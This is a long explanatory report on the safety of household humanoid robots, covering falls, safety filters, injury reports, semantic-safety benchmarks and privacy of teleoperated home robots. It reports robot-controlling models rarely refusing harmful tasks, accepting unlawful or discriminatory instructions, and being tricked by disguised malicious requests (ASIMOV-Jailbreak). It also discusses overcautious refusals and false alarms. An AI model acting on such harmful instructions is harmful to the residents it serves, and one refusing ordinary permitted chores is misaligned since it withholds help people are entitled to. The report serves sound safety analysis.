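The safe way to stop a humanoid is to have it crouch or sit down under control. But that takes time and needs working motors, sensors, software and battery, any of which may have failed. The robot can also lose its balance quickly. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) describes a typical sequence from videos of humanoids, in which a foot slips slightly, the torso twists and the centre of mass shifts sideways within about 1.2 seconds. A balance controller can make many adjustments in that time, but a frail person nearby may not be able to take even one step away.

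The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable when still. ISO's draft safety standard for actively balanced robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers only industrial settings. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also concludes that standards lag behind the technology.

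### Lighter, softer and steadier bodies

The simplest remedy is a lighter robot, which hits more gently and releases less energy when it falls, without needing sensors. A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.6 metres would release about 177 joules, a third as much as the larger one. But it would lift less, and might be of little use for steadying somebody getting out of a chair.

Padding also works without sensors. In the chest example, a pad as stiff as the chest would raise the permitted speed from 0.54 to 0.76 metres per second. The pad would need to be thick enough to compress by 11 millimetres, because it no longer helps once it has flattened completely.

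*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes falls by a humanoid with and without protective padding. The padding reduced the area of the robot's surface exposed to pressures above 10 megapascals from 675 to 143 square centimetres, and the robot moved as well as it did without padding. But the robot fell onto the ground, not onto a person, and 10 megapascals is three or four times the pressure ISO allows for brief contact with an adult's chest. Padding on a home robot would also have to withstand hot fat and years of wiping.

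*Tendon drives* make a robot's arms lighter by placing the motors in the body, where they pull cables that move the arms, much as muscles in the forearm move the fingers. 1X's NEO robot uses them. If an arm's effective mass fell from 15 to 3 kilograms, the permitted speed would roughly double, to 1.06 metres per second. However, the cables stretch and wear, so they need maintenance, and the arm is less precise because the controller has to allow for the stretch when estimating the hand's position. Tendon drives also do little to make falls less dangerous, because the robot still carries the weight of the motors.

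If a fall is unavoidable, software can still control how the robot lands. In *SafeFall* (2025), a predictor monitors the robot's own movements and switches control to a separate policy for falling once it is too late to recover. Because metal doesn't absorb impacts or heal as flesh does, such policies spread the impact and keep it away from fragile parts. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot learned to brace its upper body with an arm bent into a triangle and to spread its legs. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) lets engineers choose which parts the robot protects.

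These methods all protect the robot. A policy trained only to land softly has no reason to avoid landing on a person, who is softer than the floor. Spreading the arms and legs also widens the area in which the robot can hurt someone. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), which trains one policy to prevent falls, soften them and get up again, mentions earlier methods that steer a fall. To steer away from people and pets, a robot would have to know where they all were at that moment, including any behind it, and have an empty space to fall into.

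A wide, heavy base on wheels prevents most falls, because the robot stays upright with the power off. It needs sensors mainly to avoid driving off the top of a staircase. It can't climb stairs, it may catch on rugs and door sills, and it can still tip over if it reaches too far with a heavy load. A robot that balances on only two wheels can fall just as a humanoid does. For fetching and tidying in a flat on one floor, a stable wheeled base seems clearly the better choice.

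### A safety layer over the learned policy

Nobody can read a learned policy's weights and confirm that it will never swing an elbow into somebody. Engineers can instead put a *safety filter* between the policy and the motors, which checks each command and changes it if necessary. The most common kind uses a *control barrier function*, $h(x)$, a number that is positive when the robot's situation $x$ is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter enforces one condition:

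$$\dot h(x)\geq-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is how fast $h$ is changing, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineers choose. The closer the robot gets to danger, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose $h$ is the distance in metres between the robot's hand and the child, minus a margin of 0.3, and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. When they are 0.8 metres apart, $h$ is 0.5 and the gap may close at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.4 metres it may close at only 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.3 metres it may not close at all. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's own among those that meet the condition, so it changes nothing when the policy's command already meets it. The filter can stay the same while the policy keeps learning.

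*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added such a layer to π0.5, the model from Physical Intelligence, without retraining it. The arm's obstacle avoidance rate improved by more than 50%, and task success rose by nearly 10%. The paper also proves that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the system has identified and measured it accurately. That is a large assumption, because a vision-language model has to pick out the single most critical obstacle from a camera image. Avoiding one obstacle isn't enough in a kitchen with a child, a dog and a full kettle.

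*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended this filter to cover the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper, and made it track a moving obstacle. In simulation, the share of attempts with a collision fell from 66% to 27%, and the share in which the robot finished the job without a collision rose from 29% to 50%. A real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

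That is a big improvement, but three collisions in sixteen attempts would be intolerable if the obstacle were a child. A child would also be harder to avoid. The simulated objects moved at 5 centimetres per second, and the filter updated their position every quarter of a second. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 75 centimetres between updates. The filter also assumes that the obstacle keeps its shape and height, and it does not prevent collisions with the robot's elbow or upper arm.

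The filter's behavior when it finds no safe command matters even more. Agarwal's version carries out the policy's original command. Stopping would be a better default for a fixed arm, but a humanoid instead needs a prepared way to reach a stable position.

Safety filters on humanoids differ mainly in how they locate obstacles. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes one that relied on an Apple headset and another that used distance sensors on the robot's arms. The headset-based filter would not work in a home where nobody wears a headset. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) presents a filter for mobile robots that needs only an ordinary camera. Its developers first tested the filter among simulated people.

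The same mathematics can constrain the robot's speed instead of its distance from people, as Zanella and colleagues note. A permanent speed cap needs only the sensors in the robot's joints, so it still works in the dark or when a child is behind the sofa. It slows every chore, but that matters little when the resident is reading in the next room. A household robot should probably have a permanent cap as well as a camera-based filter, so that if the camera misses a child, any collision is slow. Neither measure prevents burns when the robot gently hands someone a cup of scalding tea, because that danger depends on what the object is and who is nearby.

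### Injuries and near misses in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent injury happened at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, where a humanoid performing martial arts kicked a kindergarten boy in the abdomen (Lim, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, 5 June 2026). He had leaned in close during a spinning kick. He crouched down in pain but was reportedly not seriously hurt. Several news outlets covered the event and there is video of it, though the identification of the robot as a Unitree G1 comes from local media.

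*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". They may well be right, which is the problem, because the robot was carrying out a programmed routine and the organisers had left a child within its range. A rope barrier two metres from the robot would probably have prevented the kick without any sensors.

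Lim estimates that a G1 kicks with a force of about 100 newtons. That is just over a third of what ISO allows for brief contact with an adult's chest, and it is also below ISO's lower limit for the abdomen. Either the estimate is too low, or a blow that ISO would accept for an adult can make a small child double over.

Lim also mentions a G1 whose swinging arm injured a child during a dance at a festival in Shanxi in March, and a robot that left its track at a sports event and hit a spectator. These cases are less certain, and the report gives few details of either.

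Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure, which makes a robot meant for homes, sued the company on 21 November 2025. He alleged that it had fired him after he warned that its robots could "fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*).

Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* adds that the suit alleges impacts in tests at twenty times the pain threshold, and that a robot gashed a steel door. A summary of the complaint by the law firm DDG also lists a near miss. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. Publishing the impact tests would do much to settle how hard the robots can hit.

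Viral clips are even weaker evidence. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, August 2026) describes a Chinese robot that ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out sparks. The clip shows that a fast robot can fall violently, but it is not a report of an injury, and people share such clips because they are spectacular.

Wen's collection, the nearest thing to a systematic record, contains 126 hazardous events involving humanoids, taken from 48 research papers, 15 industrial reports and 63 online videos. The largest group is falls onto a person, with 18 events, followed by blows from an arm or torso, with 15. Another 12 involve crushing or pinching during a handover, which the woman's robot would perform every time it brought her tea. The events come from industrial work and from what people chose to publish or film, so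 they don't show what share of all humanoid accidents are falls onto a person. There seems to be no public register of injuries from home robots or humanoids like the one for driverless cars, and nobody can calculate an injury rate without knowing how many hours the robots worked near people.

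## Can a robot recognise that an ordinary request is dangerous?

A robot that scalds somebody with a cup of tea has failed at *semantic safety*, which means avoiding harm that depends on what things and requests mean, not just on collisions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as many common-sense constraints that are hard to list in full. For example, a robot shouldn't put soft toys on a hot stove or serve peanuts to a person with a nut allergy.

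### The same request for different people

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care-home resident telling a robot to run a bath, "nice and toasty". A temperature that suits a healthy adult could burn an old woman with thin skin, and if she has lost feeling in her feet she may not notice in time. Whether a request is dangerous often depends on who is present and what the robot knows about them:

| Request | Harmless if | Dangerous if |
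|---|---|---|
| "Run me a hot bath" | The bather can feel the heat and get out quickly | The bather has poor feeling in her feet or can't climb out alone |
| "Give him some toast and peanut butter" | The child has eaten it before | The child has a nut allergy |
| "Put the shopping away" | The bleach goes into a locked cupboard | The bleach goes beside the squash, and a child helps himself on Saturday |
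| "Clear the hall" | The robot moves shoes and boxes | The robot also puts away the walking frame |

A robot can identify peanut butter with a camera, but somebody has to tell it about a child's allergy, and it has to link that fact to the right child. In the bleach example, days may pass between the robot's mistake and the injury, so a robot that only checks whether anyone is in danger now would find nothing wrong.

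Some of these hazards can be prevented even if the robot doesn't understand them. A valve that limits the temperature of the bath water protects the woman however the robot interprets "toasty". But nobody can fit a safeguard for every hazard in a flat, so the robot will have to recognise some of them.

### Four chances to miss a hazard

Suppose the woman asks for tea on the low table while her four-year-old grandchild is visiting. The robot has to see the child, know that hot tea within a child's reach is dangerous, and choose a safer plan, such as using the high sideboard. It then has to notice if the plan stops being safe, perhaps because the child has climbed onto a chair next to the sideboard. If it got each of these right 95% of the time, it would get all four right only 81% of the time.

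Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, a study from Toshiba's research laboratory in Cambridge, tested knowledge and planning alone. They gave nine language models written descriptions of simulated homes, so the models didn't have to see anything. In the first part, the models judged 1,000 single actions, half of them dangerous. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe when the burner is cold but not when it is hot. Four of the results show how widely the models differed:

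| Model | Dangerous actions recognised | Safe actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 10.4% |

In the second part, the models had to plan 243 whole chores, with about 22 steps each, in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 hazards. One chore was to microwave a slice of potato on a plate. There was a metal spoon in the microwave, one plate was metal, another was dirty and had a knife on it, and one potato was past its date. The plan also had to end with the fridge closed and the stove off. Gemini-3-pro completed 78% of the chores safely, and every other model completed less than 65%.

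Some of this drop from recognition to planning occurs because an agent must avoid every hazard in a chore. An agent that avoided each of 12 hazards 99.2% of the time, independently, would avoid them all in 91% of chores. The rest of the drop suggests that models planning a long chore fail to account for hazards they can recognise, though some of the failed plans may have been incomplete rather than unsafe. These models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may well do better.

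CAPSafe provides little evidence about hazards that depend on people, such as an allergy or a weakening grip, because its hazards come from the properties of objects, such as being metal, hot or out of date. This limitation matters a great deal for the example household.

### Hazards that appear during a task

A robot can do something dangerous during a task and still leave the scene looking safe, for example by pouring tea next to a power strip and then moving the strip away. IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks, covers such cases. According to *EMBGuard* (2026), the test checks some safety conditions immediately before each action and others only at the end. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026), which uses scenarios from IS-Bench, counts an attempt as safely successful only if the robot meets both the task goal and the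 safety goal.

Other hazards grow while the robot is busy elsewhere. *SPOC* (2026) pairs a risky chore with an unrelated one in each test, and the agent can't see the whole home at once. It has to turn off a tap or a hot appliance within a set number of steps. A robot could realistically face this problem if it starts running a bath and is then asked to find somebody's glasses.

One way to catch such mistakes is to have a separate model watch the robot. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests how well models that interpret images and text can detect a household robot's unsafe actions, and proposes a two-part monitor that works on live video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that plans a robot's tasks and follows their progress. It now uses raw video instead of still images to catch spills and slips as they happen. This could limit the damage from a spilled cup of tea, but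 the tea may already have landed on someone.

### Requests a robot should turn down

A robot should refuse plainly harmful instructions, but older tests found that robot-controlling models rarely did. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises two of these tests. In SafeAgentBench, which has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, agents refused only 5 to 10% of the hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, which has 1,350 hazardous tasks, even models that perceived the scene well almost never refused.

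In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models to make decisions for robots about people with different characteristics. Models discriminated, for example by labelling "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. They also accepted dangerous and unlawful free-form instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids, which would effectively confine a woman who depends on a walking frame to her chair.

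The experiments used text without moving a robot, and the work first appeared in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often current models refuse. The discrimination could be more persistent, and it is harder for a household to detect because the woman sees only how the robot treats her and cannot know that it would have trusted somebody else.

### How Google DeepMind wrote the ASIMOV questions

The best-known tests of semantic safety come from Google DeepMind and are named after the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Sermanet and colleagues needed pictures of dangerous scenes but could not stage them with real people, so they altered frames of ordinary homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people with head-mounted cameras. A language model generated an edit that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew it. The language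 model then wrote situations and instructions to go with the new picture, and people voted on which instructions were undesirable.

The same request can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. However, a model could answer many of these questions without looking at the picture, so the team wrote another 159 instructions by hand for 59 pictures. One was "Place finger under this", which is harmless or not depending on what "this" is.

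Another set of questions came from records of 338,265 injuries treated in American emergency departments in 2023. A language model turned the hospital notes into situations. In one, a 68-year-old woman is about to stand on a chair to reach the top shelf of her closet. To make a question harder, the model added a fact that should reverse the answer.

Hospital records are a good guide to how people hurt themselves, but a robot might hurt them in slightly different ways. For example, a person who takes a dish from a hot oven feels the heat and warns the others at the table, but a robot with metal grippers can put the same dish in front of a child without feeling that it is hot.

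The collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, nearly all of them for training. The evaluation set has 2,273, and people labelled 1,140 of those.

### Written rules for robots

Sermanet and colleagues also produced *robot constitutions*, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that engineers add to a model's instructions. For each invented scene, the language model wrote rules that would have prevented the harm, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Software then combined thousands of these rules into one list. The most successful method went through them one at a time and added a rule only if the list didn't already cover it or conflict with it.

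The model then revised the rules in three steps:

1. It invented a case in which following a rule would give a bad result.
2. It amended the rule to deal with that case.
3. It repeated the process until it found no more such cases.

Asimov's first law, that a robot may not injure a human being, would forbid a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. This is more sensible but vaguer, since somebody has to judge which harm is smaller.

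Revising one constitution raised the model's agreement with people's judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than with human-written rules or no rules, but the model still disagreed with people in nearly one case in six. Not all of those disagreements concern injuries, because the voters judged whether an instruction was *desirable*, which includes matters of taste.

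Some of the generated rules would make a robot unbearable if it followed them literally. One requires it to get consent before performing any action, so a robot that loaded the dishwasher in 61 actions, as Figure's did, would have to ask 61 times.

The main attraction of a constitution is that people can read and change it. The woman could add her rule about chocolate and the dog, and a factory could require the robot to stop whenever a person comes near. Sermanet and colleagues say people should carefully review any constitution before using it, and describe theirs as research examples, not as a basis for safety guarantees.

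A rule can only help if the robot recognises when it applies. The ban on chocolate does nothing if the robot can't distinguish chocolate biscuits from plain ones in its camera images. The model that checks a plan against the rules may also miss the same dangers as the model that made the plan. Sermanet and colleagues propose a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before the robot moved, but they had not built one. If both parts ran the same model, separating them would protect against tampering more than against errors that both parts make.

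### The newest versions and their scores

Google DeepMind has since extended the tests. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests, for instance, whether a model knows that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child shouldn't get hot coffee. ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help may be the most useful of these in a home, because the robot often lacks a fact that somebody in the next room could supply.

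The latest addition, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. It tests whether robots resist unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. Researchers have shown on commercial robots that malicious instructions can defeat safeguards of this kind.

The most striking safety figure published with Gemini Robotics 2.5 is 99.5% resistance to such requests, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the 99.5% belongs to Gemini 4 Argon, a model that helped to develop the robot system, and Google DeepMind did not identify it as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. The two figures may therefore not be comparable. If they are, the share of attacks that succeed has fallen from 18% to 0.5%. The 99.5%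 also measures resistance to deliberate trickery, whereas most people in the example household will ask for things in good faith. A high score doesn't show that the robot would take the child into account when the woman asks for tea.

Hardly any of these figures come from real robots. The ASIMOV questions of 2025 consist of text, pictures and video, and CAPSafe, IS-Bench and SafeAgentBench all use simulated homes. Sermanet and colleagues demonstrated a robot rejecting actions that broke its constitution, but their 84.3% comes from the written and pictured questions. The real-robot result published with Gemini Robotics 2.5 is a 96% success rate at picking and packing in a trial with Mercedes-Benz, which does not measure safety. A real home would probably be harder than a simulated one because the robot would also have to find the hazard in a dim or cluttered room.

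Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If each of three safeguards independently missed one hazard in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. This calculation applies only to hazards that every safeguard can catch. Force limits don't prevent scalds from hot tea, for example, so fewer safeguards protect against them. The models can also stop when they detect people entering the work area, but Google DeepMind warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

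### When refusing is the mistake

A robot that won't hand over a kitchen knife will never cause an injury with one, but it also won't be much help with cooking. Some test scores hide this problem, because a robot that refused every request would get a perfect refusal rate. CAPSafe avoids it by ensuring that every chore has at least one safe plan, so an agent that does nothing fails. In IS-Bench, however, telling agents to reason about safety step by step made them safer but worse at completing their tasks.

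Even a robot that rarely misses a danger can raise too many false alarms. Suppose a home robot has to judge 1,000 actions a day, one of which is dangerous. At its CAPSafe error rates, Gemini-3-pro would miss a danger only about once every four months, but it would raise 227 false alarms a day. Qwen3-32B would raise 66 a day and miss a danger about every 12 days. The true number of false alarms should be much lower, because CAPSafe's safe actions are of kinds that can be dangerous, and most household movements aren't. But even ten needless questions a day would probably teach the woman to say yes without listening, even when the action is dangerous.

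Refusing can be dangerous too. If the robot won't bring the knife, the woman will go to the kitchen and get it herself, perhaps without her walking frame. It is usually better for the robot to find a safer way to do what she wants. It can put the knife down on the chopping board instead of passing it to her, and it can fetch things from the top shelf so that nobody has to stand on a chair.

Sometimes a request has no safer version, as when the woman wants salt on her food against her doctor's advice, or a third glass of sherry. The carer could advise against it, but would normally have to accept the woman's decision as long as she understands the risk. It is hard to see why a robot should have more authority than the carer. A reasonable rule is that the robot may warn her once about a risk to herself and then do as she asks, unless that would endanger someone else, for example by leaving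 hot tea where her grandchild can reach it.

This rule depends on her understanding the risk, and that understanding may change. If her memory begins to fail, an obedient robot might bring her morning pills twice because she asked twice. The robot may well be the first to notice the repetition, and it should check before bringing a second dose. But people who know her and her doctor should decide whether she can still make her own choices. If the robot could decide alone that she cannot, it could then treat her objections as further evidence of confusion. It might also make that decision too readily because she is 78, which would be the kind of discrimination Hundt and colleagues warn about, even if well meant.

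She could settle part of this in advance. While she is well, she could tell the robot never to bring her more than one dose of pills in a morning, whatever she says later, and name the person who may change that instruction.

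## Who can watch or control a household through its robot?

A robot can notice that a 78-year-old woman has asked for her morning pills twice only if it keeps a record of the first request. That record may protect her, but it could also reach the robot's maker, a remote operator, a relative or an intruder. Some of them might also be able to move the robot's arms.

### What the robot records and where it goes

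The humanoid that 1X is selling to households has two 8.85-megapixel cameras that can take 90 images a second, four microphones, and wifi, Bluetooth and 5G connections, according to its product page, *NEO*. At three bytes per pixel, uncompressed video from the cameras alone would come to about 4.8 gigabytes a second, far more than a home internet connection can carry. Engineers therefore have to choose what the robot processes itself, what it sends away and what it discards.

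| What a home robot records | What it uses this for | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Finding objects, avoiding people | Faces, letters, medicines, people undressing |
| Sound | Hearing requests and cries for help | Private conversations, including the carer's phone calls |
| Maps and movements | Planning routes | The layout of the flat and when each room is empty |
| Touch and force | Holding a cup without crushing it | How firmly the woman grips the cup |
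| Past requests | Remembering preferences | Her routines, health and visitors |

A small amount of data can be more sensitive than a large amount. A one-line note that the woman who lives there naps from two to three would be more useful to a burglar than an hour of video of an empty hall, which may take up gigabytes and reveal nothing.

A robot can find its way around without sending pictures anywhere. Amazon says its wheeled home robot, Astro, processes navigation data on board. Astro sends images to Amazon's servers only for features such as video calls, live viewing in an app and recorded patrols. NEO's on-board computer handles perception, reasoning and safety-critical functions "without heavy cloud computing", according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). But a robot that interprets images on board can still send copies to its maker for training.

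Menik and Jayalath suggest running fast processes such as balance on the robot, while slower ones such as long-term memory and social reasoning may run on other computers. This makes sense because a robot that had to wait for a server to correct its balance could fall. But if those computers are outside the flat, the information most likely to leave it is also the most personal, such as what the robot remembers about the household.

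### Why adaptation needs more data

A robot that adapts to a household needs a history of it. Suppose it checks the hall door every hour for eight weeks to learn when the door is usually open, which gives 1,344 observations. A rhythm model with one daily and one weekly wave reduces these to seven numbers, so the robot can delete the observations. But someone with those seven numbers could still infer when the carer is usually there and when the woman is alone.

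Her weakening grip is a harder case. According to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026), NEO's hands have touch sensors and can control their force. A year of readings might show that her grip was weakening before anybody noticed, and the robot could start bringing her half-full mugs. But the readings would also be a medical record she never asked anyone to keep. Storing one number a week, and no video of her hands, would probably be enough to show the trend.

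Improving a skill takes much more data. An engineer who wants to know why a robot drops cups needs recordings of the drops, and a robot needs old recordings to rehearse old skills. Menik and Jayalath see an advantage in a robot that stays active between chores, because it can use the idle time to gather training data. In the flat, that would mean recording when nobody had asked the robot to do anything. They acknowledge that the perception a robot needs to adapt also increases the amount and sensitivity of the information it holds.

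Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, calls this "virtually impossible to completely unwind" in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). Residents therefore have a real choice only if the company asks their permission before training.

### When a person takes over the NEO

1X booked orders for 10,000 NEO robots within five days in October 2025. In April 2026 it promised that the first would ship that year, but it was giving priority to its own staff, who were testing the robots in their homes. At the start of November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming". There seem to be no reports that any paying customer had received one by early December, so the company's privacy promises are largely untested outside its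 employees' homes.

Those promises matter because NEO depends heavily on human operators. None of the tasks it performed for a Wall Street Journal reporter was autonomous, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that during Expert Mode sessions, which owners book in advance, the employee steering NEO can see through its cameras and hear through its microphones.

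1X has announced several protections for households that use its NEO robot. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners use an app to choose when an operator may take over and for which tasks. Lights on the sides of the robot's head, called "ear rings", change colour while an operator is active. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports that the company can blur people in the operator's view and that owners can mark no-go zones.

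No-go zones limit where the robot goes but don't limit what its cameras can see. NEO's cameras have wide-angle lenses, so an operator could look through an open bathroom door while the robot is in the hall. Blurring depends on software that finds the person in every image. If the software succeeded in 99.9% of images, at 30 images a second, an operator would receive about 18 unblurred images in ten minutes.

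Privacy also depends on how much the software blurs. The Robot Report mentions only faces, and blurring those alone would leave the carer recognisable by her voice, uniform and build. Blurring whole bodies would protect the carer better but make some jobs more dangerous, since an operator handing tea to a frail woman needs to see her fingers close round the mug. The sensible solution is to bar remote operators from handing people hot drinks.

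Households have always let strangers in to clean, and a remote operator is in some ways less intrusive than a cleaner because he can't pocket anything. But the woman can get to know a cleaner and notice when the cleaner opens a drawer, while she can't see who is wearing the headset or whether somebody else is looking at the screen.

The documents that buyers have accepted so far settle little about who can watch or control a household through its robot. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) don't mention remote operators, and they defer the terms of sale until purchase. The $200 deposit stops being refundable 14 days after the company invites a customer to order, so the woman should insist on seeing the terms of sale before then. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) mainly covers information from the website and from orders. It doesn't mention the robot's cameras, microphones or maps, and it sets no fixed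 period for keeping data. It allows 1X to disclose information to the authorities in response to lawful requests, and to transfer customers' information if someone buys the company. The policy was written for a website, so it isn't evidence of how 1X will treat video from bedrooms, and buyers need a policy that covers that video.

In its published answers to customers, 1X says that it doesn't sell data from household tasks or use it to build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to train the robot. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has been blunter, saying that people who buy the robot are "OK with that social contract". These statements may be compatible, because opting out of training is different from refusing an operator, who needs live video even if nobody keeps it. An owner who refuses both loses the robot's help with every chore it can't do alone, which at first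 may be most of them.

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that learns from data in their homes. Of 870 people, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 340 called a robot that learns this way a "total breach of privacy", and 48 were happy for it to train in their homes. These were volunteers answering a light-hearted question, so the results are a rough guide at best.

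Customers of a cheaper service have less choice about being recorded. In August 2026, Tau Robotics was offering visits by a remotely operated humanoid cleaner in San Francisco for $30. Antipov (2026) reports in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей* that the robot's cameras record the interior and what the residents do, that the recordings help to train AI, and that customers can't switch the cameras off during cleaning. The company can presumably charge so little partly because it gets the recordings.

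### Leaks and break-ins

The best-known leak came from workers with access to the pictures rather than hackers. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken pictures in 2020 that later reached social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. Contract workers who labelled the images for AI training had posted them in online groups. iRobot said that the robots were not the ones it sold and that the testers had agreed to recording. Encryption between the robot and the server would not have prevented the leak, because the workers needed to see the pictures. Blurring people before the images left the robot, or sending far fewer images, might have prevented it.

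Intruders have also taken control of robots. In October 2024, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that intruders had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities that May. They used one to shout racist abuse at a family and another to chase a dog. Ecovacs promised a security update. Fortune reported that a man accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI robot vacuum cleaners in early 2026. DJI issued updates to fix the security flaw.

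Robot vacuums matter most for now because there are so many of them. In October 2026, Corbett was still warning in *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* that hackers may be able to access the data the vacuums collect.

An intruder who takes control of a humanoid could also cause physical harm. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a weakness in robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 humanoid, that could let an intruder take full control of one robot and spread the attack to others nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would distribute the updates. Another group found that a G1 was regularly sending information about its condition to servers in China without notifying its user.

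NEO's listed top hand speed is 8 metres per second, whereas the permitted speed for a light arm touching an adult's chest in the earlier example was about 1 metre per second. 1X presumably limits the speed near people, but if that limit is set in ordinary software, an intruder who took control of the software could remove it. A better design would put the cap in the motor controllers, where neither a remote operator nor an intruder could raise it. The robot should also accept only updates that it can verify came from its maker, and the maker should commit to supplying them for as long as people are likely to keep the robot. Most of the studies in Sárosi's review concentrated on physical safety, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity.

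An intruder who took control of a robot might also reach other devices in the home. Koetsier describes 1X employees using detached NEO heads to control televisions and connect up their homes. If the woman's robot could also unlock her front door, whoever controlled the robot could let somebody in.

### People who never signed anything

The carer did not agree to 1X's terms, and she may not feel free to object to the robot if she needs the work. Owners are usually advised to ask permission. Google tells owners of its home cameras that they are responsible for using them appropriately, and recommends getting visitors' consent before using face recognition. That advice suits cameras that stay where the owner puts them, but a robot's camera can follow the carer from the kitchen to the bedroom. Owners can also set Astro to detect a person it doesn't recognise, so a replacement carer might trigger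 a recording by arriving for work.

Recording could also help the carer by clearing her of a false accusation, and it might protect the woman from abuse. But neither purpose justifies filming the woman while the carer washes and dresses her. The robot could leave the room at those times, though it could not help then. For the rest of the visit, the carer and her employer should know in advance what the robot records and who may see it.

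A four-year-old can't give meaningful consent. 1X states in its privacy policy that it doesn't knowingly collect children's information, which is plausible for a website but impossible for a robot that has to see a child to avoid hitting him. His parents could consent to the robot detecting him but not storing his face or voice. Other guests could at least get a notice at the door and a way to ask for the cameras to be turned off.

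Family members can watch one another through the robot without hacking it. NEO's owner can monitor and steer it from anywhere in the world. If the woman's son set up the account, he could check whether she had fallen, but he could also see who visited her and how much sherry she drank. She could use the same app to watch the carer from her bed. In a violent relationship, the account holder could move the robot's camera around the home and control its hands. It is unclear whether the robot's ear rings change colour for a relative as they do for an employee.

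The woman should have her own login and be able to remove her son's. The robot could ask her aloud before connecting him. If she didn't answer, it would connect him only if there was good reason to think she had fallen. Asking first would delay help by perhaps a minute, but her son could no longer look in without her noticing.

### What the safeguards cost

Processing data on the robot protects privacy with little loss of performance for navigation and simple preferences. It limits difficult reasoning more, because a robot can't carry as much computing power as a data centre. NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts four hours, which leaves about 210 watts on average for the motors, sensors and computer together. A robot that shares no data also can't combine its experience with that of other robots in a fleet. If someone steals or resells the robot, its memories go with it unless the owner has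 erased them or the robot has encrypted them.

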